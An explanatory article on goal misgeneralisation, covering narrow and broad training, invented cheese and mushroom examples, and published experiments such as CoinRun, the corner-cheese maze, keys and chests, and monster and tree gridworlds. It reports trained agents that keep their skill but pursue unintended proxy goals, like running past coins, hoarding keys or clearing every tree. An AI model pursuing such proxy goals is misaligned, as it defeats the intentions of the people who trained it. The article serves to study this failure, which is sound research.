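# How learned categories fail when training environments are too narrow or too broad

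## What does it mean for training to be too narrow or too broad?

In machine learning, developers build a computer system by collecting examples or setting up an environment for practice, instead of writing the rules for the task themselves. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters) until it scores well. After developers deploy the system (put it to use), it has to handle situations that nobody scored in advance, using whatever regularities it picked up in training.

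Those regularities can fail in two ways. Training is too narrow when it holds constant something that later varies, so the learned rule breaks when that thing changes. Training is too broad when it produces one rule for many cases, but deployment depends on a difference between those cases or requires more precision than the rule provides. Adding variety is the obvious way to fix narrow training, but it can make training too broad.

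### What training covers

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto, in the second edition of their textbook, describe it as learning what to do in each situation so as to maximise a numerical reward. The learner, called an agent, tries actions and shifts towards those that brought high rewards, without being told which action is right. Its policy is the resulting mapping from situations to actions. In supervised learning, the kind studied in most machine learning research, a person supplies the right answer for each example ("tumour" or "no tumour"), and the system learns to extend those answers to new cases. In both kinds of learning, the feedback covers only the situations that appear in training.

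The training distribution is the set of those situations together with how often each one occurs. For example, Procgen is a suite of simple video games from OpenAI in which a program generates each level, or layout, from a numerical seed. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the usual protocol in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trains on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. The difference between the training score and the test score is the generalisation gap. They point out that a small gap doesn't prove an agent is good, because an agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero.

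Procgen's 200 training levels are a random sample from the same range as its test levels. Often, though, new situations come from a different range or in different proportions. Researchers call this distribution shift, and they call the situations out-of-distribution, whether training never contained them or contained them only rarely.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treats all data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one hospital or one wildlife camera. Each domain has its own distribution P and a weight q, and the mixture is q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … . Deployment changes the weights, which produces two kinds of shift. If a weight goes from zero to something positive, the system faces a domain that training never contained, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals is used in another one.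 If the weight was already positive and merely changes, the system has trained on the domain but may still perform poorly on it. For example, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time on the Americas and 32.8% of the time on Africa, although its training images covered both.

In the formula the line between never and rarely is sharp. In practice it blurs, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge as much: a domain may be present in training at so low a frequency that either description fits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a rare traffic sign that appears in a few training images and that the model may still fail to learn. The line is worth drawing all the same, because it affects what developers can do. If the sign is in the data at all, they can count those images more heavily. No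 reweighting will turn a zero into anything else. (The technical vocabulary is unreliable here. Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for familiar groups in new proportions, while *BREEDS* (2020), another set of benchmarks, uses the same phrase for groups that training never contained.)

The link between a familiar feature and the right answer can also change. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates features that appear in only one of the two environments from features that appear in both but relate differently to the right answer. Colour is a feature of the second kind in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. It strongly predicts the label in training, but the correlation flips in the test. A system that relied on colour therefore gets the answers wrong, even though both colours are familiar.

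### Learned categories

A system cannot learn a separate response to every possible situation, so it has to group situations together. A learned category is a set of situations that a trained system treats alike, whether or not its designers have a name for it.

In reinforcement learning theory, the exact counterpart of a learned category is a state abstraction, a function φ that maps each detailed state s to a simpler abstract state φ(s). Two states are equivalent when φ maps them to the same abstract state. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a behaviour learned for one abstract state then applies automatically to every detailed state that maps to it. This makes the grouping useful but also risky, because the behaviour carries over even to states in the group for which it is wrong. When a neural network does the learning, designers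 usually do not write φ and have to guess at the grouping from what the system does.

### Narrow: the cheese in the corner

In an invented example, much simpler than the published gridworld experiments, an agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid with no walls. In every training level, a piece of cheese lies in the opposite corner, and reaching it earns a reward of 1, with no bonus for speed. The designers want the agent to go to the cheese, but the rule "go to the far corner" earns the same reward in every level, so the training data favours neither rule.

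Now the designers place the cheese at random in any of the 24 cells other than the starting one. An agent that learned to seek cheese still gets it every time. An agent that learned to seek the corner takes four steps across and four down. Whatever the order of those steps, it enters eight cells, including the corner, so it reaches the cheese by accident one time in three (8/24).

As that accidental third shows, an agent can score well above zero while being completely indifferent to the intended goal, so real results should be compared with the score an indifferent agent would get. (That score depends on the size of the grid. For an n-by-n grid it is 2/(n + 1), so a nine-by-nine grid gives one in five.) In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) worked out such a baseline for CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent has to reach a coin,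 by measuring how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Agents whose training always had the coin at the right-hand end of the level mostly ran past it when it was elsewhere, but they missed it less often than the baseline agent did, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them, though not much.

In the same grid, rarely moving the cheese from the corner can be almost the same as never moving it. Suppose the cheese is in a random cell in a share p of the training levels and in the corner in the rest. The corner-seeker's average reward is now 1 − (2/3)p. If p is 3%, it averages 0.98 and the cheese-seeker averages 1, so the intended rule earns only 0.02 more. All of that difference comes from distinguishing levels, where the corner-seeker earns less than the cheese-seeker because the cheese lies off its path. "Go to the far corner" is a proxy goal, meaning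 one that earns nearly full reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

### Broad: one category for food and poison

For the opposite trouble, again invented, imagine an agent that forages for mushrooms. An edible one earns +1, a poisonous one −5, and leaving a mushroom alone earns 0. The agent has a single category, "mushroom", that covers both kinds. In the woods where it trains, 10% of the mushrooms are poisonous, so eating one is worth on average

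0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4

and the agent learns to eat what it finds. At a new site 60% are poisonous. The same habit is now worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−5) = −2.6

per mushroom.

The agent has eaten both kinds of mushroom many times, and only their proportions are different at the new site. If a fraction p of the mushrooms is poisonous, the expected reward for eating one is 1 − 6p, so the habit still benefits the agent as long as fewer than one mushroom in six is poisonous.

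An agent with two categories, which eats the edible mushrooms and leaves the others, earns 0.9 per mushroom in the training woods and 0.4 at the new site. The one-category agent was therefore already earning half a point less per mushroom in the training woods, but its positive score hid the shortfall. Retraining it at the new site would teach it to leave all mushrooms alone, which would stop its losses but earn nothing. To earn 0.4 per mushroom there, it would need to distinguish edible mushrooms from the others.

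### Two senses of "too broad"

The mushroom agent's category is too coarse to capture a distinction the agent needs. People also call training too broad when it covers such a wide range of conditions that the learned rule is a compromise among them.

Suppose a robot pushes every box with the same force. A light box needs 2 units of force and a heavy one needs 10, and the penalty for using the wrong force is the square of the error. If the robot trains on equal numbers of light and heavy boxes, the best single force is 6 units, which gives a penalty of 16 on every box. If it trains only on light boxes, it learns to use 2 units, which gives no penalty on light boxes and a penalty of 64 on heavy ones. If the warehouse handles only light boxes, the broader training makes the robot worse at its job.

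Both problems have the same mathematical form, an average over something the rule ignores, but they look different in practice. The forager's rule of eating every mushroom is exactly right for most of the training cases and disastrous for the rest, so a tester who examines the poisonous mushrooms separately will find the fault. The box robot is mediocre everywhere, so there is no single bad case to find. The repairs also differ, since the forager needs a finer category, while the robot needs either a narrower range of boxes or a way to tell which kind it has.

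That last option depends on what the policy can observe. In Kirk and colleagues' formalism, each level has a context, the settings that distinguish it from other levels, which the policy may or may not observe. A policy that receives the episode's history can adapt even to a hidden context. For example, a robot that observes how far the box slid on the first push can adjust the second.

Developers often choose a wide range on purpose. In domain randomisation, a program draws the properties of each training environment at random from a chosen range, typically in simulation, in the hope that the real world will fall inside the range or close to it. This is a sensible precaution, but it may produce a compromise policy. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the designers know about where the system will be used.

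### Capability failure and goal misgeneralisation

So far "failure" has meant only a low score, but how the system fails also matters. In a capability failure, the system loses its competence and gets stuck or acts at random. In goal misgeneralisation, it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional space full of obstacles and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. (Langosco and colleagues illustrate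 the same kind of failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the image.) The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot just as skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included them.

No one ever rewarded the agent for following a bot as such, so this case differs from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, in which the developer or user gives the system an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. In the cheese example, too, the reward was correct, since it was given for cheese.

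An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or moving at random would usually have given their agent a score of 0 or 1, whereas following the wrong bot took its score well below zero. Improving an agent can also make its behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with separate models of how the world works and what is good. A better model of the world should reduce capability failures, but if the model of what is good is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

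Researchers have tried to define, in terms of behaviour, what it means for software to "pursue a goal". Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is optimising some reward and one in which it is a device running a fixed policy. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation when the path is more probable under the first explanation but the intended reward is low. For Shah and colleagues, the behaviour need only be consistent with some goal, which the system need not represent internally. But the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task.

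In the bare five-by-five grid, an agent that replays a memorised list of moves earns as much reward as one pursuing either goal, but it has no real goal of its own. If it starts from another cell, it walks into the edge. Langosco and colleagues list a sufficiently diverse training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralisation because agents tend to memorise without one. The dangerous kind of narrowness therefore occurs in training that is otherwise quite varied, such as training with many different layouts but the cheese always in the same place.

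The mushroom eater is harder to classify. It eats mushrooms competently while its reward falls, which seems to be enough for Langosco and colleagues to call it goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would agree if poisonous mushrooms look different and brief retraining would teach the agent to sort them. If the agent's inputs don't distinguish poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, the failure is one of capability.

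Agents can show consistent, goal-like preferences even in situations outside their training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects, a choice it had never faced in training. For each agent, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects it would reach first more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although the training reward did not require this consistency.

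### Narrow or broad for what?

Whether a training set is too narrow or too broad depends on where the system will be deployed. If the cheese will always be in the corner, an agent that has learned to go to the corner will do perfectly well, and scattering the cheese in training would be wasted effort. The mushroom habit does more good than harm in any wood where fewer than one in six mushrooms are poisonous. Real datasets show the same dependence. While assembling the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues found several datasets with clear distribution shifts but no appreciable loss of accuracy, including one for object recognition in self-driving cars across locations, and left them out. Kirk and colleagues go further and argue that the class of generalisation problems is so wide that a method that improves generalisation in some settings could well harm it in others. If they are right, a claim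 that one method generalises better than another needs to specify the deployment.

It also matters how far an input is from the training data and in which directions, which the term "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes a hypothetical network that learns to recognise forks with three to five tines, from many angles and in many lights. A six-tined fork and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table are both out-of-distribution, but the first differs from the training data in only one respect and the second in several.

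Modern language models are a more complicated case because they have more than one training distribution. Developers first train them on a huge body of text (pretraining), then on examples of instructions with good responses, then commonly on human preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that an input can be familiar from one stage and foreign to another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which pretraining may have covered and the instruction stage may not. If a model fails in that case, the problem is in following the instruction, and more knowledge would not help. They add that developers often disclose little or nothing about their pretraining data. Outsiders then cannot compare training with deployment directly, and have to infer what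 the training left out from the model's behaviour.

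## What do gridworld agents do when their training was too narrow?

A gridworld is an environment of square cells that an agent moves between. An experimenter can list everything that varies in it, fix one of those things during training, and vary it in the test. The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation came from gridworlds and from arcade-style games that are hardly more complicated. In most of them, the agents kept their skill but used it to pursue something that had never itself earned a reward.

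### Two proposals from 2019

Matthew Barnett and Evan Hubinger each posted a design for such a demonstration in 2019, before anyone had produced one. Barnett's environment is a maze containing keys and chests. Any key opens any chest, opening a chest uses up the key, and only opening chests earns reward. The agent would train with many chests and few keys, so it might learn to collect keys for their own sake. It would then be tested with many keys and few chests. Barnett had in mind the human craving for calories, which evolved where food was scarce and persists where it is plentiful.

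Hubinger proposed training an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marked the end, and then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, go to the end as intended, or navigate competently to the arrow. One reader of the proposal admitted to not knowing, on seeing the larger maze, whether the exit or the arrow was the real goal. An agent trained only on the small mazes could not tell either, because the exit and the arrow were in the same place.

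Langosco and colleagues turned both ideas into experiments, although in their mazes the object is the intended goal and the place is the proxy. They added a platform game and a maze with coloured objects. All four environments are altered Procgen games, and the agents saw only pixels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, whose layouts varied widely while one chosen feature stayed the same.

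The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an actor and a critic together. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO uses those estimates to work out which moves turned out better than expected.

### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places within reach, the agent still dodged and jumped as well as before, but it usually went past the coin to the end of the level.

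This behaviour fits both "move right" and "go to the wall". To distinguish the two, the researchers first compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, although in a typical run the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

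The actor and the critic learned different proxies from the same levels and the same reward. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, meaning that the two tend to prefer different rules among those that fit the data. This is a problem for anyone trying to infer an agent's goal from its critic, because here that would have led to a wrong prediction of what the agent does next.

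Several groups have since repeated the CoinRun experiment. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaged the results over ten training runs with different random seeds, and found the same failure. Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the original training with the same number of levels and steps, and its standard agent also misgeneralised.

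In the most informative repeat, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain. The agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely at the misplaced coin itself. To find out why, they trained two more systems on the test levels that only decided when to call the expert. The one given the screen image called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features called for help 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges.

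Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not capture the coin. If that is right, the agent has learned a category something like "a level to run through", and a coin halfway along would make no difference to it, which is different from noticing the coin and preferring the wall. This may not be true of every agent, since the coin did seem to have a slight influence on those that Langosco and colleagues trained. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often.

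### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they put it in other places during the test, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. The agent seems to have learned a place as its category, as in the invented five-by-five grid, but this agent could find its way through mazes it had never seen.

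*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later tested a network from the same project that had trained with cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five region. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, forcing the agent to choose, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

Three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. This is strange for an agent that has to walk around walls, and it suggests that the agent goes for the cheese when it sees it nearby. The learned rule is roughly "go to the cheese if it looks close, and otherwise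 head for the top right", which is more complicated than "go to the corner".

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of internal values) at one layer of the network tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze whose cheese was in a different place, the most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This agent therefore had a category for cheese and did not always act on it, whereas the CoinRun agent may have had no category for coins. A plausible reason is that the cheese moved around within a region during training, so the agent had to locate it, while the coin never moved.

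### A yellow line and a yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match either the shape or the colour of its old target. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, so it seems to have learned the category "yellow thing".

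The agent misgeneralised if its designers wanted it to seek lines, but it did well if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The training reward is equally correct for both goals.

Some of the 89% may reflect what the agent could see. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that this made line objects invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. In their own simplified maze, which removes this difference, the first agent they trained still preferred the gem. Across more than 1,000 agents, however, the preference depended on the colour channel and the random seed.

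### Too many keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a keys-and-chests game with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

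The habit helped in training because there were fewer keys than chests. The number of chests an agent can open is limited by whichever is scarcer, keys or chests. With 5 keys and 10 chests, each additional key lets the agent open one more chest, so a key is worth nearly as much as a chest. With 10 keys and 5 chests, any key after the fifth is useless, and fetching it takes time. The agent had apparently learned that keys are good, which is true only while they are scarce.

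Collecting keys differs from the corner and the yellow gem because it is a means to the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this proxy was also easier to learn, since an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests. The mistake does little harm here, because an agent that collects every key can still open every chest afterwards. It loses time and any reward it fails to reach before the episode ends. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt the environment for its training experiments. It treats levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as ones where following the proxy loses little reward, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing levels.

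### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

Langosco and colleagues tried their test for goal misgeneralisation in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The test compares an "agent" explanation of a path with a "device" explanation, using a method called agents and devices that Laurent Orseau, one of the team, had developed earlier with others.

On the "agent" explanation, the path comes from something heading for a particular cell. The calculation gives every accessible cell the same weight beforehand, as well as the true goal, wherever that happens to be. For each possible goal it works out how probable the path would be if the agent took the best step most of the time and a random step otherwise, and it averages over all possible shares of random steps. On the "device" explanation, the path comes from a fixed table that looks only at the kind of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and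 returns a move, again with some random steps. In symbols, for a path τ,

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible tables d

where η is the weight that each goal or table has beforehand. The results for four kinds of path were as follows. A lower figure in the middle columns means that the explanation makes the path more probable.

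| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random wandering from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old place, the gap between the two explanations is 15.9, which makes the path about e^15.9, or eight million, times as probable for an agent as for a device. For the wanderer, the device explanation is favored by roughly fourteen to one. The method separates lost competence from purposeful movement, but it gives the same score, 0.9999, to an agent with the wrong goal and an agent with the right one, and only the low reward distinguishes them.

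The researchers scripted these paths rather than recording them from trained agents. The wanderer, for example, moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the familiar route, which it then follows to the end. The table therefore shows that the formula sorts clear-cut cases correctly, but it is not a diagnosis of the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues concede that in large environments a sensible weighting of goals is hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable.

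*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a trained agent that fails in the same way as the wanderer. It learned on a single layout, with the goal in the top right corner and the lava in a fixed position. Its policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. Even before the layout changed, the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. This is a capability failure, as one would expect after training on one layout instead of 100,000, although the case study calls it goal misgeneralisation.

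### Monsters that run out

Shah and colleagues built two gridworlds in which the agent's own actions create an unfamiliar situation. In the experiments described so far, the experimenters created it by moving an object or changing a ratio.

Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that begins with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

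The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same behaviour. After that, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields when there were no monsters left and shields were useless. Over the whole test, they gathered more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

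Monsters were always present in the short training episodes. Nobody had set this as a parameter; it followed from the length of the episode. The short-episode agents still ate apples after the monsters had gone, but fewer of them, so Shah and colleagues place their learned goal in the middle of a spectrum between "always prefer shields" and the intended rule. Even in the short episodes, the agents got points for apples and none for picking up a shield.

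### Trees that run out

In Tree Gridworld there is no separate test. An agent lives in a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees, earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, and learns continually without the world ever being reset. New trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

so it is about 0.24 with six trees and 0.09 with one. With none it is one in a million. An agent that keeps six trees standing can chop nearly three times as many in the long run as an agent that keeps one, and an agent that takes the last tree may wait a very long time for another.

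The agent started out moving at random and rarely hit a tree, so the grid stayed full. At this stage, chopping better always brought more reward, so the agent's experience so far fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". As the agent improved, its reward rose to a peak, and then it cleared the grid and earned almost nothing for a long period. After that it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and eventually it chopped eagerly when seven or more were left and hardly at all when there were six or fewer. Shah and colleagues show one randomly picked run in detail and report the same pattern with other seeds. When they set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

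In this case, the agent's training data are everything it has experienced so far. That experience was too narrow because an incompetent agent cannot cause deforestation, and so cannot learn about it. Continual learning corrects the mistake only if something remains in the environment to learn from afterwards.

This may not be a wrong goal, since the agent had arguably just not yet found out what happens when the trees run out. Shah and colleagues apply the label "goal misgeneralization" to the moment just before the crash, when the agent chops competently and its behaviour fits "chop as fast as possible" better than the intended goal. The label is defensible for that moment, but it adds little to the simpler explanation that the agent learned to chop well before it had experienced a shortage of trees. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes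 a developer's rebuild of the environment from its published description, done as groundwork for a replication.

### How much arranging the examples took

Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and that such examples therefore provide little evidence of how often it happens. Members of the team later described the work involved, informally and from memory.

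The researchers knew from the start which mechanism they wanted Monster Gridworld to show, but they had to adjust the setup quite a bit to get it. At first the agents learned to escape the monsters without shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In the published version, each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. Other agents never learned to plan a path properly, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning helped little. Tree Gridworld was meant to be a never-ending version of the same game, but the researchers could not find a learning algorithm that worked on it. They removed the shields, switched to trees, and then needed only a little more tuning. They also tried many ideas that never worked well enough to publish. The agent that followed a bot around a course of coloured spheres needed no such adjustments, because the researchers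 came across it without trying to produce it.

Hubinger warned in 2019 that a demonstration could be trivial. If a designer makes two rewards coincide exactly on the training data, it is not surprising when the agent follows the wrong one. The CoinRun and corner-cheese experiments are open to this criticism. They do show that an agent can remain skilled in an unfamiliar level while pursuing the wrong goal, which was not obvious beforehand, since it might have lost its skill too. The keys and monsters experiments are harder to dismiss as trivial, because their training rewards distinguished the proxy from the real goal at least a little, and the agents still acted on the proxy.

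None of this gives a failure rate. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring one by checking what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralisation when they vary.

### Is the "goal" only a description?

One could accept all the results and still object to the word "goal", because any behaviour maximises some reward. If the reward is 1 for exactly the moves a system makes and 0 for anything else, even a stone lying still counts as a perfect optimiser. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by scoring a system against things other than its own actions, such as the states it reaches.

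Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. In their example, a mouse in a grid walks to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the mouse might or might not still go if it could only eat the cheese later. Each further condition gives a slightly different goal that fits the same walk, and they see no general way to choose among these goals. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

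The maze research gives them some support. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* says that the researchers had expected a corner goal and a cheese goal, and had dismissed runs that fitted neither as "exceptions". They now think the agent's goals are richer than those two. Langosco and colleagues say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists. They describe the keys agent's goal as "collect as many keys as possible, sometimes visiting chests", but a goal of collecting the keys first and then opening the chests would fit much of the same behaviour.

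But a description of an agent's goal also predicts what the agent will do, and some of these predictions are wrong. If the CoinRun agent's goal had been to go to the wall, it would have stopped at a permeable wall, but it never did. The forum post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the general point with two players of noughts and crosses who play identically, although one searches for winning moves and the other looks up every move in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays optimally, while the other loses to any competent opponent. Calling only the first player goal-directed therefore predicts a difference in their future play that no record of their past games could show.

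Brown and Young provide a broader test of the same kind. Their preference scores predicted most of the agents' choices between pairs of objects, and those pairs included a colour and two shapes that none of the agents had met in training. If the experimenters had merely read the preferences into the behaviour, there would be no reason to expect the scores to predict choices that were not used to fit them.

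Evidence from inside the network also suggests that the agent's behavior is at least partly driven by where the network registers cheese. Mini and colleagues raised a single internal value, out of 32,768 at that layer, in one of the channels that track cheese. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, so it gave the researchers only partial control.

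The objection is strongest as a warning about precision. "Move right" is a good summary of what the CoinRun agent did in the levels that people tried, but several other summaries might fit those levels too and imply different behavior in the next unfamiliar one. The failure is real either way, because the reward fell. The summary becomes a problem when someone uses it to predict what an agent will do somewhere new, as the maze researchers did when they set aside the runs that did not fit.

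## When several categories fit the training data, which one is learned?

In CoinRun's training levels, an agent earns as much by running to the end as by going for the coin, so something other than the reward determines which it learns to do. Researchers have worked out part of the answer exactly for simple classifiers, but to study agents in mazes they have had to train hundreds of them and see what each one goes for.

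### Equal in training, different afterwards

Shah and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. A network with parameters θ computes a function f_θ, and training searches for a θ that scores well on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on that data but give different outputs on the test data, in which case the test score depends on which setting the search finds. That depends partly on chance, since the parameters start from random values, and partly on inductive bias, the learner's tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit.

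D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. In a population of N people, S of whom are still susceptible, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

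dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to N and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Their forecast depended on the value of D they started from.

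The same thing happens in pipelines that people use in practice. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genes of a mostly British group, each using different representatives from clusters of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on British test data, but their performance there was only weakly related to their performance on non-British data (a rank correlation of 0.135). They also trained 100 versions of a language model, which differed only in their random seeds, to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Image classifiers that varied only by seed also diverged on distorted pictures.

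A model can rely on a misleading feature for reasons other than underspecification. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and the marks may reflect information that the photograph lacks. If they do, the most accurate predictor on such photographs has to use the ink, so every retrained copy will have the same defect. Retraining with a new seed is an easy way to look for underspecification, because the defects it causes differ from copy to copy.

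Ordinary validation does not help choose among the candidate models, because it tests them on held-out examples from the training distribution, where they perform equally well. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses this fact to define a measure of underspecification. The measure is the volume in parameter space of the largest set of models that all have low training and validation error but disagree on nearly every out-of-distribution input, divided by the volume of all the models the network could represent. Choosing among the models in that set requires other information, such as examples from the new setting or an expert's knowledge of which features matter.

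### Does the simplest rule win?

One popular guess is that training finds the simplest rule that works. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives a geometric reason. In a space of three parameters, a rule that fixes one of them leaves a plane of solutions, while a rule that fixes two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to reach the plane. "Go to the end of the level" presumably fixes fewer parameters than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The post presents this as an untested intuition, and a commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns its rules probably matters more.

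*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rule a model learns also depends on the amount of data. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. With a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, recording the true labels takes about 0.47 bits per example. If a fully accurate rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the shortcut, it gives the shorter total after roughly 2,100 examples. In the paper's experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

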